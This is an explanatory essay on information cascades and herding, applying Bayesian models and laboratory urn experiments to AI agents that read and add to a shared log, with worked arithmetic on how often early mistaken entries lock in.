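# Information cascades and herding among AI agents that read a shared log

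## How an information cascade forms, with numbers

An information cascade occurs when people who decide one after another, and can see the earlier choices, all act the same way whatever their own evidence suggests. Copying makes sense for each of them because earlier choices usually reflect something that the earlier people knew. But a copied choice reveals nothing about the copier's own evidence, so later people can't learn from it. If the first few choices are mistaken, everyone who follows may repeat the mistake. Economists developed the theory in the early 1990s to explain fads and fashions, and have since applied it to investment booms, elections and doctors' treatment habits.

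Groups of AI agents now work in a similar arrangement. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a terminal or a search engine, and writes down what it did or concluded. Agents on the same job often begin by reading a shared log, which is a document, record or message history that several agents read before acting and add to afterwards. Each addition, or entry, may give only a conclusion or also include the evidence for it. Whether a mistaken entry near the top of the log can lead every later reader to follow it depends partly on how language models behave, but first on arithmetic, which a small example can show.

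Suppose that a web service has begun to drop requests. There are two possible causes, A (a faulty configuration file) and B (a leaking database connection), and they are initially equally likely. Agents take turns. Each one reads the log, runs one diagnostic test and adds an entry containing only the words "cause A" or "cause B". The test result is the agent's private signal, which the other agents cannot see. The signal accuracy, q, is the probability that a private signal points to the true cause. Most of the arithmetic below uses q = 2/3, so one test in three misleads. Errors are independent, so one misleading test does not make the next more likely to mislead. Every agent tries to get its own entry right and does not consider what the others will learn from it.

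### The two models of 1992

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) opens with an example in which 100 diners arrive one at a time at two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all start out believing that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each diner also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the diner whose tip favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second diner infers the first one's tip and sees that it cancels her own, so she relies on the 51% and also chooses A. She would have chosen A with either tip, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. All 100 eat at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second diner had followed her own tip, the third and everyone after would have chosen B. Banerjee uses the term "herd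 externality" for the harm that one person's sensible copying does to those who choose later.

His formal model differs from the restaurant example in that people choose from a continuous range of options, exactly one of which has a payoff, and some people have no signal at all. The software fault is much closer to the binary example in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). In that example, people adopt or reject a behaviour that is equally likely to be worthwhile or not. Each person gets one independent signal of fixed accuracy and sees every earlier decision but none of the earlier signals. The agents' log has the same structure, with "cause A" and "cause B" in place of "adopt" and "reject".

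### Agents 1, 2 and 3

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, is easiest to apply here with odds. A test that points to A multiplies the odds of A against B by q/(1−q), which is 2 when q is 2/3. A test that points to B divides the odds by the same number. Two opposing tests therefore cancel out, and only the difference between the number of tests pointing to A and the number pointing to B matters.

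When Agent 1 starts, the log is empty and the odds are even. If its test points to A, the odds become 2 to 1 in favor of A, a probability of 67%, and it logs "cause A". Anyone who reads that entry can infer the test result.

Agent 2 starts from those 2 to 1 odds. If its own test also points to A, the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%, and it logs A. If its test points to B, the odds return to even. Suppose that an agent facing even odds follows its own test. Banerjee assumes this, and so do Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues in the basic model of *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of thirty years of this research. Under this rule, Agent 2's entry always matches its test, so later readers can recover that result too.

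If both entries are "cause A", agent 3 has odds of 4 to 1 in favour of A before it runs its own test. A test pointing to A would raise the odds to 8 to 1, and a test pointing to B would lower them to 2 to 1, which still favours A. Agent 3 therefore logs "cause A" whatever its test shows. This is the right choice even after a B result, because A still has a 67% chance of being the true cause.

The cascade starts with agent 3, which would have logged A whatever it found. Agent 4 can work this out, so it learns nothing from the third entry and faces the same 4 to 1 odds. It logs A too, as does agent 5, and nothing in the model stops the pattern from continuing.

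If the first two entries disagree, they cancel, and agent 3 is in the same position as agent 1. In general, a cascade starts once one answer leads the other by two entries. The public belief is the probability that the log alone justifies, before the reader adds its own signal. When one answer leads by a single entry, the public belief is as strong as one private signal, so a contrary signal can still offset it. When the lead reaches two, the public belief is stronger than any single signal, so no agent's own signal can change its entry.

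### How often the cascade is wrong, and how soon it starts

Take the entries in pairs, as Bikhchandani and colleagues do in the survey. Until a cascade starts, every entry reveals a test result. If the two tests in a pair disagree, the log is level again and the next pair starts afresh. If they agree, one answer leads by two and the cascade begins. Both tests are right with probability q² and both are wrong with probability (1−q)², so a pair sets off a cascade with probability q² + (1−q)². Given that it does, the chance that the cascade is on the wrong answer is

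(1−q)² / (q² + (1−q)²).

At q = 2/3 this is (1/9)/(5/9), or 20%. Each pair of entries has the same chance of starting a cascade, so the expected number of pairs is 1/(q² + (1−q)²). The expected number of entries before the cascade is twice that, or 3.6 at q = 2/3, and it stays below four even when the tests are barely better than chance. At q = 2/3, the chance that no cascade has started after ten entries is (4/9)⁵, less than 2%.

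For comparison, suppose that nine agents attach their test results to their entries and a tenth goes with the majority result. At q = 2/3, that majority is wrong 14.5% of the time.

| Signal accuracy q | Chance that the cascade is wrong | Expected entries before it starts | Chance that the majority of nine pooled signals is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 40.1% | 4.0 | 37.9% |
| 2/3 | 20.0% | 3.6 | 14.5% |
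| 0.70 | 15.5% | 3.4 | 9.9% |
| 0.80 | 5.9% | 2.9 | 2.0% |
| 0.90 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 0.1% |

At nine signals, the gap between the pooled and cascade error rates is modest for weak tests, but it widens as agents join because only the pooled error keeps falling. With 101 pooled signals at q = 2/3, the majority is wrong less than one time in a thousand. With 101 agents that log only their conclusions, the error is still 20%, because nearly all of them ran a test whose result never reached the log. Reading the log does reduce each agent's error from the 33% it would have using its own test alone, but the drop to 20% is only about two fifths of the improvement that pooling all the tests would bring.

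The 20% chance of a permanently wrong log assumes that tied agents follow their own signals, which gives the lowest error of the three tie rules compared here. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues instead let a tied decision maker toss a coin. The second choice then sometimes matches the first by luck, and the chance of a wrong cascade at q = 2/3 rises to 28.6%. If tied agents always copied the previous entry, the first entry would decide everything and the error would be 33%, the same as for a single test.

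A permanent mistake is seven times as likely when agent 1's test is wrong as when it is right. If the test is wrong, the wrong answer leads by one entry. With probability 1/3, agent 2's test is also wrong and a wrong cascade begins. With probability 2/3, agent 2's test is right, the two entries cancel, and the log starts afresh with its usual 20% chance of going wrong. The total is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/5), or about 47%. If agent 1's test is right, the log ends up wrong only if agent 2's test is wrong and the fresh start then goes wrong too, which has probability 1/3 × 1/5, or about 7%. A wrong test for agent 50 has almost no effect, because a cascade has almost certainly begun by then and agent 50 would write the same entry regardless of its test.

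The order of the test results can determine which conclusion the log stays at. If the first four tests come out A, A, B, B, the third and fourth agents disregard their own results and the log stays at A. If the same results come out B, B, A, A, the log stays at B, although the evidence is the same and evenly balanced in both cases. In this sense the model predicts lock-in, where an early conclusion persists even though later private signals would have overturned it had the agents used them.

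### A thousand entries and one contrary test

If an agent opens the log and finds a thousand entries that all say "cause A", it should be 80% confident in cause A when q = 2/3. The first two entries reflect two test results and give odds of 4 to 1. The other 998 add nothing, because the agents that wrote them would have written "cause A" whatever their own tests showed. Wolitzky (2022), in *Observational Learning and Herd Behavior*, a lecture for a networks course at MIT, makes the same point about rational people in general: they do not grow more convinced as the run continues, because they understand that the later choices carry no information. An agent that treated each entry as a separate test would arrive at odds of 2^1000 to 1. To get the correct figure, it has to know that the other agents had also read the log and how they would interpret it, which is a strong assumption that the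 model makes.

The cascade rests on so little evidence that a little more can end it. Bikhchandani and colleagues call a cascade fragile if the public release of one more signal, of the same quality as a single decision maker's own, could make the next decision depend on private evidence again. Suppose that, in the log of a thousand entries, someone runs a test that points to B and posts the output itself where every agent can read it. The odds against B fall from 4:1 to 2:1. If the next agent's own test also points to B, the odds become even, and the agent follows its own result and writes the log's first "cause B" entry. The group then starts learning again from even odds, as it did before the first entry.

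If the cascade was wrong and the posted result is correct, the log is in the same state as after one misleading first entry. The group then reaches the right answer 53% of the time, where before it had no chance. If the cascade was right and the posted result is misleading, the group ends up wrong only 7% of the time. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how occasional public releases of information affect a line of 1,000 people. With signals that are right 75% of the time, the probability of being in the correct cascade at the end was 0.81 with no releases, 0.86 with one release on average, and 0.98 with ten.

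Breaking the cascade takes evidence that readers can recognise as evidence. A bare "cause B" in the middle of the run would not do it in the 1992 model, because nobody in a cascade has a reason to write one. The 1992 paper assumes that onlookers would carry on as though the deviant had made the expected choice. Other treatments allow for dissenters who are known to be better informed, and then a lone dissent can matter a great deal. The evidence must also be strong enough, and how strong depends on how agents break ties. If they toss a coin, a public signal slightly weaker than a private one is enough to break a cascade, since the second of the two founding choices may have been a toss. If tied agents follow their own signals, both founding entries reflect real tests, and the posted result has to be at least as good as one of them.

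The timing of public information also matters. Suppose the group posts a test result to the log before agent 1 starts, and this test is very slightly more accurate than the agents' own. No single private signal can outweigh it, so agent 1 and everyone after it are in a cascade from the start. Their decisions all rest on that one test, and the error rate is about 33% instead of the usual 20%. The survey gives this as a case in which extra public information makes the average decision worse. The 1992 paper proves that everyone should welcome public information once a cascade is under way, so the same test result would not do this harm if it were posted then.

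Cascades are more fragile than other kinds of conformity. When people conform because they fear punishment, or because a product becomes more useful as more people own it, each new adopter makes the pattern harder to break. But a cascade of a thousand is as easy to break as a cascade of three. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this "precarious stability". Without anyone intending it, the group becomes unanimous, yet its behavior is easy to change.

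### Cascades, herds and posts that spread

A herd is a run of identical actions, whatever its cause, although Banerjee uses "herding" to mean essentially what others call a cascade. In the agents' log, a cascade always produces a herd, but agents can also form a herd without one. Suppose ten agents run tests that are 95% accurate, and none of them reads the log. About 60% of the time, all ten will log the correct cause. This herd is not a cascade, because any of the ten would have logged something else if its test had come out differently. Agents that share a bias, or that all read the same misleading error message, can also agree completely without copying anyone.

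Agents can also learn from one another and settle on one action without ever entering a cascade. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, a set of Ohio State University lecture notes on a 2000 paper by the economists Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen, includes an example in which signals vary continuously in strength up to some maximum. The public belief gets closer and closer to the level at which it would outweigh every possible signal, but never reaches it. From some point on everyone takes the same action, often the wrong one. Yet at every step there was a small and shrinking chance that someone would receive a signal strong enough to make them act differently, which would have changed later beliefs drastically. A group stuck on the wrong action is in much the same position as one in a cascade, except that a strong private signal could still have led to a correction.

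A third use of the word comes from the study of networks. *Cascading Behavior in Networks* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2010) is about diffusion, the spread of new ideas and practices through a population along its social links. Social media researchers similarly speak of a cascade when one user shares a post, followers share it again, and so on. People can take part in such a cascade without having any private evidence or setting aside what they know. If every agent in a system forwards a message to the next, that is a cascade in the network sense but perhaps not in the economists' sense, which is the relevant one for whether early errors become locked in.

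One can't tell from the log alone whether the agents copied one another or ran honest tests, because a thousand entries reading "cause A" look the same either way. The two cases differ in what an agent would have done with other evidence, so one can test for copying by changing an agent's private signal and seeing whether its action changes. This is hard to do with people, because they remember the first time they faced the choice. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) controlled the signals by having subjects draw them from an urn. In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Çelen and Kariv (2004) asked subjects for their beliefs as well as their choices, to separate those who had stopped using their signals from those who merely agreed.

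An experimenter can test a language model for a cascade directly by giving agent 3 the log with its two entries and a test result pointing to A, then starting again with the identical log and a result pointing to B. The same model can answer differently from one run to the next, so the experimenter needs to run each version many times and compare how often the agent logs A. If the two rates are the same, the test result has no influence on the entry. But the agent might ignore its tests whatever the log contains, or simply prefer the letter A, so the experimenter should repeat the runs with an empty log. An agent in a cascade follows its test when the log is empty and stops following it when two entries agree.

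## The assumptions behind cascades and whether a shared agent log meets them

The 20% chance of a permanently wrong log came from an example with strict assumptions. Agents wrote one of two words, all tests were equally strong and free, and nobody found out whether a repair had worked. Every agent left an entry, had evidence of its own, and knew exactly how much weight the earlier entries deserved. Since 1992 economists have relaxed each of these assumptions. Some changes remove lasting error and others make it worse. A change that helps on its own can stop helping when another assumption is also relaxed, and real logs violate several at once.

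### Entries that hold more than a verdict

"Cause A" is the best entry whether an agent is 51% or 99% sure of A. Cascades depend on entries being this coarse. If agents instead write down how probable they think A is, readers can work out every test result from the log. With q = 2/3, tests that come out A, A, B, B produce entries of 67%, 80%, 67% and 50%. The third agent would still bet on A, but readers can tell from the drop to 67% that its test came out B. When agents wrote only verdicts, the same four tests led all four agents, and every later one, to write A.

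Lee (1993), in *On the Convergence of Informational Cascades*, established the exact condition under which a sequence of choices is sure to settle on the best one. As a survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues summarises the result, wrong cascades always arise when the available choices are discrete, but disappear, under reasonable assumptions, when any change in a person's belief changes what that person does.

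Most rating scales fall somewhere in between, and adding steps doesn't always help. In the survey's version, people choose among evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and try to keep the squared distance from the truth small. If agents rate the software fault on a scale of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, a cascade starts only when one cause leads by four tests instead of two, and it is wrong 5.9% of the time instead of 20%. But a scale of 0, 50 and 100% is worse than a plain choice between A and B. An agent whose test makes it 67% sure of A has an expected squared error of 0.33 if it writes 100% and only 0.25 if it writes 50%. Agent 1 therefore writes 50% whatever its test shows, and so does every agent after it. A log that offers "A", "B" and "unclear" could fill up with "unclear" in the same way. Extra steps may not help at all when signals are very weak. At an accuracy of 51%, the survey found no gain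 from going from 3 options to 49.

Cascades can form even when agents have an unlimited choice of entries. *Informational Cascades with Continuous Action Spaces* (Huck and Oechssler, 1997) describes a case where people may pick any point on a circle and do better the closer they get to an unknown best point. Each person's signal indicates only which of two arcs contains that point. The best guess is always the middle of one arc or the other, so people use only those two points, and a cascade is certain to form. With three arcs, cascades do not form.

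The same objection applies to a free-text log. Agents can write anything in it, but this helps only if what they write varies with what they found. A three-paragraph entry that argues for cause A but omits the test result still gives later readers only the agent's conclusion. An entry with the test output attached shows them the private signal, and a log of such entries works like the pooled tests in the earlier comparison.

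The evidence may not stay in the log for practical reasons. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, mention privacy, the limited length of text that a model can process, and providers charging by the token (the unit of text in which models read and write). Sharing only some of the evidence may not prevent wrong cascades. The survey includes a model in which each person sees all earlier choices and the private signal of the person just before. Wrong cascades still form and can last forever, because the accumulated choices soon outweigh the two signals each person has, just as they would outweigh one.

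In one experiment, seeing others' conclusions alongside the evidence helped people judge correctly, even though they could have copied the conclusions and skipped the evidence. In *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026), groups of eight guessed the majority colour of an urn over twenty rounds, with a new draw for each person in every round. Some groups saw everyone's draws, and others also saw everyone's past guesses. The guesses added no information, yet the groups that saw them guessed right more often. Participants relied on other people's guesses almost only when the draws were nearly balanced and the count was hard to judge. It isn't clear that this result carries over to language models, which may be better or worse than students at adding up draws and more or less inclined to copy.

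### Decisive evidence

In the fault example, no single test was strong enough to overturn odds of 4 to 1. Smith and Sørensen (2000) examined what happens without such a limit. Signals are "bounded" if there is a limit to how strongly one signal can favour either answer, and "unbounded" if, for any level of confidence, there is some chance of a signal strong enough to overturn it. According to the abstract of a 1996 draft, wrong herds can arise if and only if signals are bounded.

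The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that signals are unbounded and that the public belief settles at 99% for the wrong answer. A small fraction of agents will still get evidence stronger than 99 to 1 against that answer and will write the opposite. Agents dissent more often when the settled answer is wrong than when it is right, so entries still carry some information. An endless series of such entries would move the belief, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled.

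Suppose, for instance, that two misleading tests have led agents to log cause A, which is wrong, and that from then on one agent in fifty runs a decisive test, one that reproduces the fault and leaves no doubt about its cause. The mistake now lasts for fifty more entries on average, and has a 13% chance of lasting for a hundred. Long runs of agreement also become evidence for the logged cause, which they were not in the basic model. If a hundred more agents write "cause A", a reader's confidence in it should rise from 80% to about 97%, because a decisive test would probably have exposed a mistake by then.

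Software work is full of tests like this. A single crash shows that a program can crash, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof. There is no comparable test for judging which market to enter or how to read an ambiguous document. Readers also have to recognise decisive evidence when it appears in the log. If the entry is only "cause B", a rational reader infers that nobody would contradict the log without overwhelming evidence, but a reader who doesn't reason this way may take the entry for a mistake. The theorem also guarantees only eventual correction, which can take a long time. According to the survey, no data could distinguish extremely strong and extremely rare signals from signals of bounded strength, and for some distributions the expected wait for a correct herd is infinite.

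Smith and Sørensen also considered people with different preferences, and found an outcome they call "confounded learning". People can no longer draw clear lessons from the history, and those of each type continue to split between two actions indefinitely. A log could reach this state if some agents are instructed to restore the service fast and others to avoid any risk to customer data. An entry such as "reverted the configuration" may then reflect either the evidence or the instructions, and the reader can't tell which.

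### Feedback on what the group chose

In the example, no agent learned whether the cause the log settled on was correct. In practice, a wrong choice that fails visibly doesn't last long. An agent that believes "cause A" will fix the configuration file, and if the service keeps dropping requests, the next reader has strong evidence against A.

Feedback is much less likely to correct a wrong choice that works tolerably well. The survey describes a model by Cao, Han and Hirshleifer in which everyone sees the result of every earlier choice. Option a yields 1 or −1, and option b yields 2 or −2. If early signals favour a and it turns out to yield 1, people may choose it forever and never learn that b would have yielded 2. For the web service, a might be a script that restarts the server every hour and prevents most of the dropped requests. Each agent records a success, and none of them looks for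 the leaking connection. If results vary by chance, a few unlucky trials can make everyone abandon the better option permanently, even when both have been tried.

The survey reports that Le, Subramanian and Berry studied buyers who leave reviews and showed that more precise reviews can make a wrong cascade more likely, because people stop using their own information sooner when public information is better.

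Agents that write code usually get feedback within minutes because they can run the program. An agent that summarises research or recommends a supplier may finish its work long before anyone knows whether it was right, and the outcome may never reach the log.

### The cost of checking

Suppose that running the diagnostic test uses some resources, however little. Agent 1 runs it and writes "cause A". If agent 2 copies this, it is right with probability 2/3. If it runs its own test and the result agrees, it still chooses A. If the result disagrees, A and B are equally likely, so A is as good a guess as B. Its overall chance of being right is 2/3 whether or not it runs the test, so the test isn't worth running. Agent 3 can work this out and faces the same choice, as does every agent after it. Every entry in the log therefore depends on one test, and the error rate is 33% instead of 20%.

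This result holds even without coarse entries or weak tests. According to the survey, Burguet and Vives, Mueller-Frank and Pai, and Ali all reached a similar conclusion in richer models: the group is sure to find the truth only if agents can get evidence at a cost arbitrarily close to zero. The two remedies described above therefore fail when testing is too much trouble, because graded entries can't reveal the results of tests that nobody ran, and a decisive test can't correct the group unless someone runs it.

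People don't follow the theory closely when they choose what information to get. *Information choice in a social learning experiment* (Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues, 2019) summarises an earlier study by Kübler and Weizsäcker in which participants could buy a private signal for a small fee. In theory only the first player should have bought one, but many others did too. In their own experiment, Duffy and colleagues made participants choose between a private signal that was right two times in three and a look at the earlier guesses. The first three players in a line of four should have taken the private signal. The third gains nothing by looking, because the two earlier guesses may disagree. But most participants began to prefer the guesses at the third position, and because earlier players had made mistakes, the private signal was the better choice even at the fourth. People therefore gathered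 too much private evidence in one design and too little in the other, so there is no single human habit that we could expect language models to have picked up.

Each tool call an agent makes to check an answer takes time and tokens, and an agent that finds a plausible answer in the log can complete its task without checking. How much this matters depends on the agent's instructions. If an operator requires every agent to run the test, agents no longer choose whether to check, which is the choice that causes the problem in these models, but they can still ignore the result.

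### Entries that nobody writes

In the basic model, the restaurant-goers and fault-finders see every earlier decision. A log may be less complete, because agents tend to record what they found and did, and an agent that looked into something and found nothing may not write an entry. These omissions can reverse the conclusion a reader draws. Suppose that ten agents each test the web service without reading the log, and only the four whose tests point to A write an entry. A reader who assumes the log is complete sees four tests for A and none for B, which gives odds of 16 to 1 in favor of A, or a probability of 94%. With the six missing results for B included, the odds are 4 to 1 against A, and its probability is 20%.

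Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, studied people in this position. Their 195 participants decided one after another whether to invest in a project that was equally likely to be good or bad. Each had a private signal that was right 70% of the time and knew how many earlier players had invested, but not how many had declined or how many had gone before. In theory, a cascade can form only on investing, the visible action. If everyone who saw no investments declined regardless of their signal, nobody would ever invest, so the absence of investments would carry no information and people would do better to follow their signals. A person whose signal favors investing should therefore invest even when the count is zero.

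Participants in groups of three did so in 71% of cases, compared with 46% in groups of 10 and 41% in groups of 19. Each participant gave a decision for both possible signals, so cascade behaviour could be identified directly. When no investments were visible, participants declined whatever their signal in 51% of cases in groups of 10 and 54% in groups of 19. They took the absence of investments as bad news and gave it too much weight. Cascades of investment, which the theory does predict, were rarer than it predicts. Once the count had reached the level at which everyone should have invested whatever their signal, participants did so in 64% of cases in groups of 10 and 51% in groups of 19.

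The mistake about silence lost participants almost nothing on average. When they had a good signal and saw no investments, the odds that the project was good were only 1.03 to 1 in a group of 10 and almost exactly even in a group of 19. But the experiment does show that a gap in the record can stop people from using their own evidence, and agents could likewise ignore their own evidence for an idea that no log entry mentions.

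A log also differs from the laboratory in that its entries usually have dates. In work by Herrera and Hörner that the survey cites, people have some idea of when they arrived, and cascades of rejection become rational. An agent that opens a month-old log and finds nothing about the database connection may reasonably conclude that others checked it and found it sound, even though it's possible that nobody looked.

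### Readers who count every entry

Rational readers discount entries that are only copies. Eyster and Rabin (2010) modeled naive readers who don't. These readers understand that people act on evidence, but they treat each action as if it reflected only that person's private signal, overlooking that the person was also watching others.

If entries are bare verdicts, naive agents write exactly what rational ones would, and the log is wrong just as often, but the naive agents are more confident in it. After ten entries for A, a rational reader is 80% sure and a naive one is 99.9% sure. Cascades among naive agents are therefore no longer fragile. Two test results pointing to B bring the rational reader back to even odds, but the naive reader needs ten, and that number grows with every entry.

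Graded entries prevent cascades among rational readers but make matters worse among naive ones. Suppose that agents state probabilities, that they don't know whether tests vary in strength, and that each agent combines its own result with all the earlier figures as if these were independent. The first two tests mislead, and the next four correctly point to B.

| Agent | Its test points to | Probability of A that a rational agent writes | Probability of A that a naive agent writes |
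|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | A | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | B | 67% | 80% |
| 4 | B | 50% | 94% |
| 5 | B | 33% | 99.6% |
| 6 | B | 20% | over 99.99% |

Agent 3 multiplies the 2 to 1 odds in the first entry by the 4 to 1 odds in the second. The second entry already includes the first, so agent 3 counts agent 1's test twice. Agent 4 counts it four times and agent 5 eight times, so later tests can't outweigh it. In this example the naive group always ends up certain of whatever the first test indicated. It is therefore wrong 33% of the time, which is more often than if the entries had given only verdicts.

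Eyster and Rabin's own model makes learning easier, with signals that range from worthless to almost conclusive and actions that reveal exactly what each person believes. Rational readers always find the truth under these conditions, but in simulations naive readers became fully confident of the wrong answer 11% of the time. In any model of this kind, rational readers who are 99% sure are right 99% of the time, so they can't often be confidently wrong. Naive readers can be, and observing others can leave them worse off on average than relying on their own evidence. *Naive Social Learning, Mislearning, and Unlearning*, a later paper on the same kind of reader, describes settings in which an early generation learns the truth and later ones "unlearn" it.

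Overestimating how much others copy also causes problems. Bohren (2016) studied a population in which some people see earlier choices and others don't. If people have a roughly correct idea of how many see earlier choices, those who do eventually choose correctly, because the independent minority keeps supplying fresh evidence. If they underestimate that number, they can become sure of something false. If they overestimate it by enough, they dismiss long runs of the same choice as copying, and their beliefs swing back and forth forever.

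An agent reading a log has little basis for this estimate. Entries seldom record whether their writers had read the earlier ones, or which parts of a conclusion came from a test and which from the log, so even a perfectly rational reader would have to guess. Experiments are needed to show how far language models count copied entries as separate evidence, but under the theory this is the assumption to worry about most, because neither graded entries nor strong signals protect against such naive reading.

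### Copies of one model

All of these models assume that later agents have private signals. Copies of the same language model that read the same files and run no tests have almost none. Their answers may still differ, because language models choose their words partly at random, but this randomness is a poor substitute for evidence. Suppose that the shared files point to the wrong cause one time in three, and that each copy reads them correctly 90% of the time. A majority vote of nine copies removes nearly all the misreadings but is still wrong 33% of the time. A majority vote of nine independent tests, each wrong one time in three, is wrong only 14.5% of the time.

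Such a group forms a herd without a cascade. Its mistake isn't lock-in either, because no later signal would have overturned the conclusion. Deleting the log and starting again could free a group from a wrong cascade, but ten copies with the same misleading files would probably write the same thing again. Agents have real private signals when they use different tools, read different files, or test the system at different times. Many teams of agents divide their work this way, so the assumption is reasonable for them, except for any biases they share from training.

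### A herding theorem for language models

Jain and Krishnamurthy have proved that a sequence of agents built on language models must herd, because with probability 1 an information cascade begins after a finite number of agents. In each of their agents, a language model reduces a piece of text, such as a user's posts, to a simple label. A separate program applies Bayes' rule to the label and the public belief, using the model's known error rates, and picks the action with the lowest expected cost. Later agents see the action but not the label. The result still holds if each agent passes its label to a fixed number of successors, which use the label in place of the action. A corollary extends the result to a chain in which most agents receive no new evidence, only text that the previous agent generated.

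In the paper's illustration, agents based on the model Mixtral-8x7B decided whether a user was spreading hate speech, using labels that were right 80% of the time. The paper shows two runs from different starting beliefs, and both ended in cascades, one on the wrong verdict. Two runs are too few to indicate how often cascades reach the wrong verdict, and the theorem gives no error rate.

The theorem is sound, but it concerns the program more than the language model. The model supplies a noisy label without reading the log, and the cascade follows from the Bayesian rule in the program. In an ordinary agent, the same network reads the log, interprets the test output and writes the next entry, and nothing forces it to weigh the log against the test output as Bayes' rule would. It might follow its own test against twenty contrary entries, or abandon a conclusive result because of one contrary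 entry.

Jain and Krishnamurthy argue that language models in general behave like Bayesian decision makers with limited attention. Their test for this needs only a record of what a model faced and what it chose, and they applied it to 200 such pairs from an agent that graded the severity of hate speech. Passing the test means that some set of preferences and attention costs could explain the choices. It doesn't show how the agent would treat another agent's conclusion, which a cascade depends on.

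### What the theory predicts for a log

Logs vary a good deal, so the middle column describes the common case.

| Assumption of the basic model | Usual state in an agent log | Predicted effect on lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Entries give only a verdict | Free text leaves room for evidence, but agents may record only conclusions | Weaker if all later agents can read the evidence; no change if entries are verdicts in more words |
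| No single signal can outweigh the log | Fails where decisive tests exist, as in much software work; holds for most judgements | Weaker, though the correction may take a long time to arrive |
| Outcomes stay hidden | Fails for code that agents can run; often holds for research and advice | Weaker if a wrong choice fails visibly; little change if it works tolerably |
| Signals are free | Fails, since every check takes time and tokens | Stronger; error rises from 20% to 33% in the example |
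| Every agent leaves an entry | Often fails, because null results go unrecorded | Stronger for whatever agents do record, and untried ideas may stay untried |
| Readers know how much of the log is copying | Usually fails, because entries don't show what their authors had read | Stronger, and it grows with the length of the log |
| Each agent has independent evidence | Holds for agents with different tools or files; fails for copies with the same context | For such copies, no lock-in in the strict sense, but shared mistakes persist anyway |

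## The urn experiment, with people and with language models

Whether these predictions hold depends on how readers weigh earlier entries against their own evidence. Economists have measured this in people for almost thirty years, mostly with the urn experiment that Anderson and Holt introduced. The experimenter secretly picks one of two urns at random. In urn A, two thirds of the balls are one colour and the rest are another, and urn B has the opposite mix. Six people then take turns. Each sees the earlier guesses, draws a ball in private, and announces which urn they think it came from. Correct guesses earn money. Each draw is a private signal with q = 2/3, and the guesses work like a log of bare verdicts.

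Anderson and Holt reported that cascades formed in most of the rounds in which they could. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades* (2007), Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues re-tallied 45 of the six-person rounds. In about nine rounds out of ten, one urn got two guesses ahead, the point at which copying should in theory begin. The run then lasted to the end in 64% of all rounds and broke in 27%. People whose own ball contradicted the run went against it more than a quarter of the time, although copying was the better bet. Nearly 5% of those whose ball agreed with the run also went against it, which is a mistake on any theory.

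The chance of a wrong cascade depends on how people break ties. In their own experiments, Goeree and colleagues found that 85% of people followed their own ball when the evidence was evenly balanced. If β is the probability of doing so, their formula for the chance that a cascade is wrong is

(1−q)(1−βq) / (1−2βq(1−q)).

At q = 2/3 and β = 0.85 this gives 23%, slightly more than the 20% of the software example.

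Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments of this type and found that the average player contradicted their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. Switching at anything above even odds would have maximized their chance of being right. When following others paid best, players earned 53% of the possible payoffs, little more than if they had guessed at random.

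Agent 3 in the software example faced odds of 2 to 1 when its test contradicted two earlier entries. The average player is therefore undecided at the point where the theory assumes that everyone copies.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) objected, in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, that Weizsäcker had estimated the signals' accuracy from the data although the true values were known. Such estimates could make sensible players look irrational. Using the true values and more data, they found that people still overweighted their own signals, but by less than Weizsäcker had found. Agranov and colleagues also cite work by De Filippis and others in which people overweight their own signal only when it conflicts with what others chose.

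### Runs that break and form again

Six guesses are too few to show whether a run would have lasted. Goeree and colleagues therefore put students in lines of 20 or 40 and used two signal accuracies, 5/9 and 6/9. The basic model predicts one cascade per line that begins within the first few guesses and never ends. Only 8 of the 116 lines of 40 people matched this prediction. In the others, somebody guessed against the run, and a new run usually formed once one urn was two guesses ahead again.

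| Signal accuracy | People in line | Lines with an unbroken run | Average runs per line | Average guesses per run | Broken wrong runs that gave way to a right one | Broken right runs that gave way to a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 20 | 5 of 116 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| 5/9 | 40 | 0 of 56 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 11.0% | 6.4% |
| 6/9 | 20 | 12 of 90 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 30.5% | 8.6% |
| 6/9 | 40 | 8 of 60 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 20.0% | 1.3% |

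This is self-correction, in which the group's choices move back towards what independent judgement would give. Wrong runs were shorter than right ones in all four conditions, and when they broke, they were more likely than right ones to be followed by a run on the other urn. The last run in a line was therefore right more often than the first. But correction was slow. On average, nearly four in five of the wrong runs that broke were followed by another run on the same wrong urn.

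Runs also broke much less often when signals were more accurate. In one extra session with draws that were right 75% of the time, 28 of 30 lines of 20 people had an unbroken run. Agents with fairly accurate tests may therefore behave more like the basic model than agents with weak tests do.

### How noisy choices correct a group

Unlike the agents in the basic model, real people sometimes go against a cascade. In the long lines, 84% of those who broke a run had drawn a ball that contradicted it, so a break is evidence that the run is wrong.

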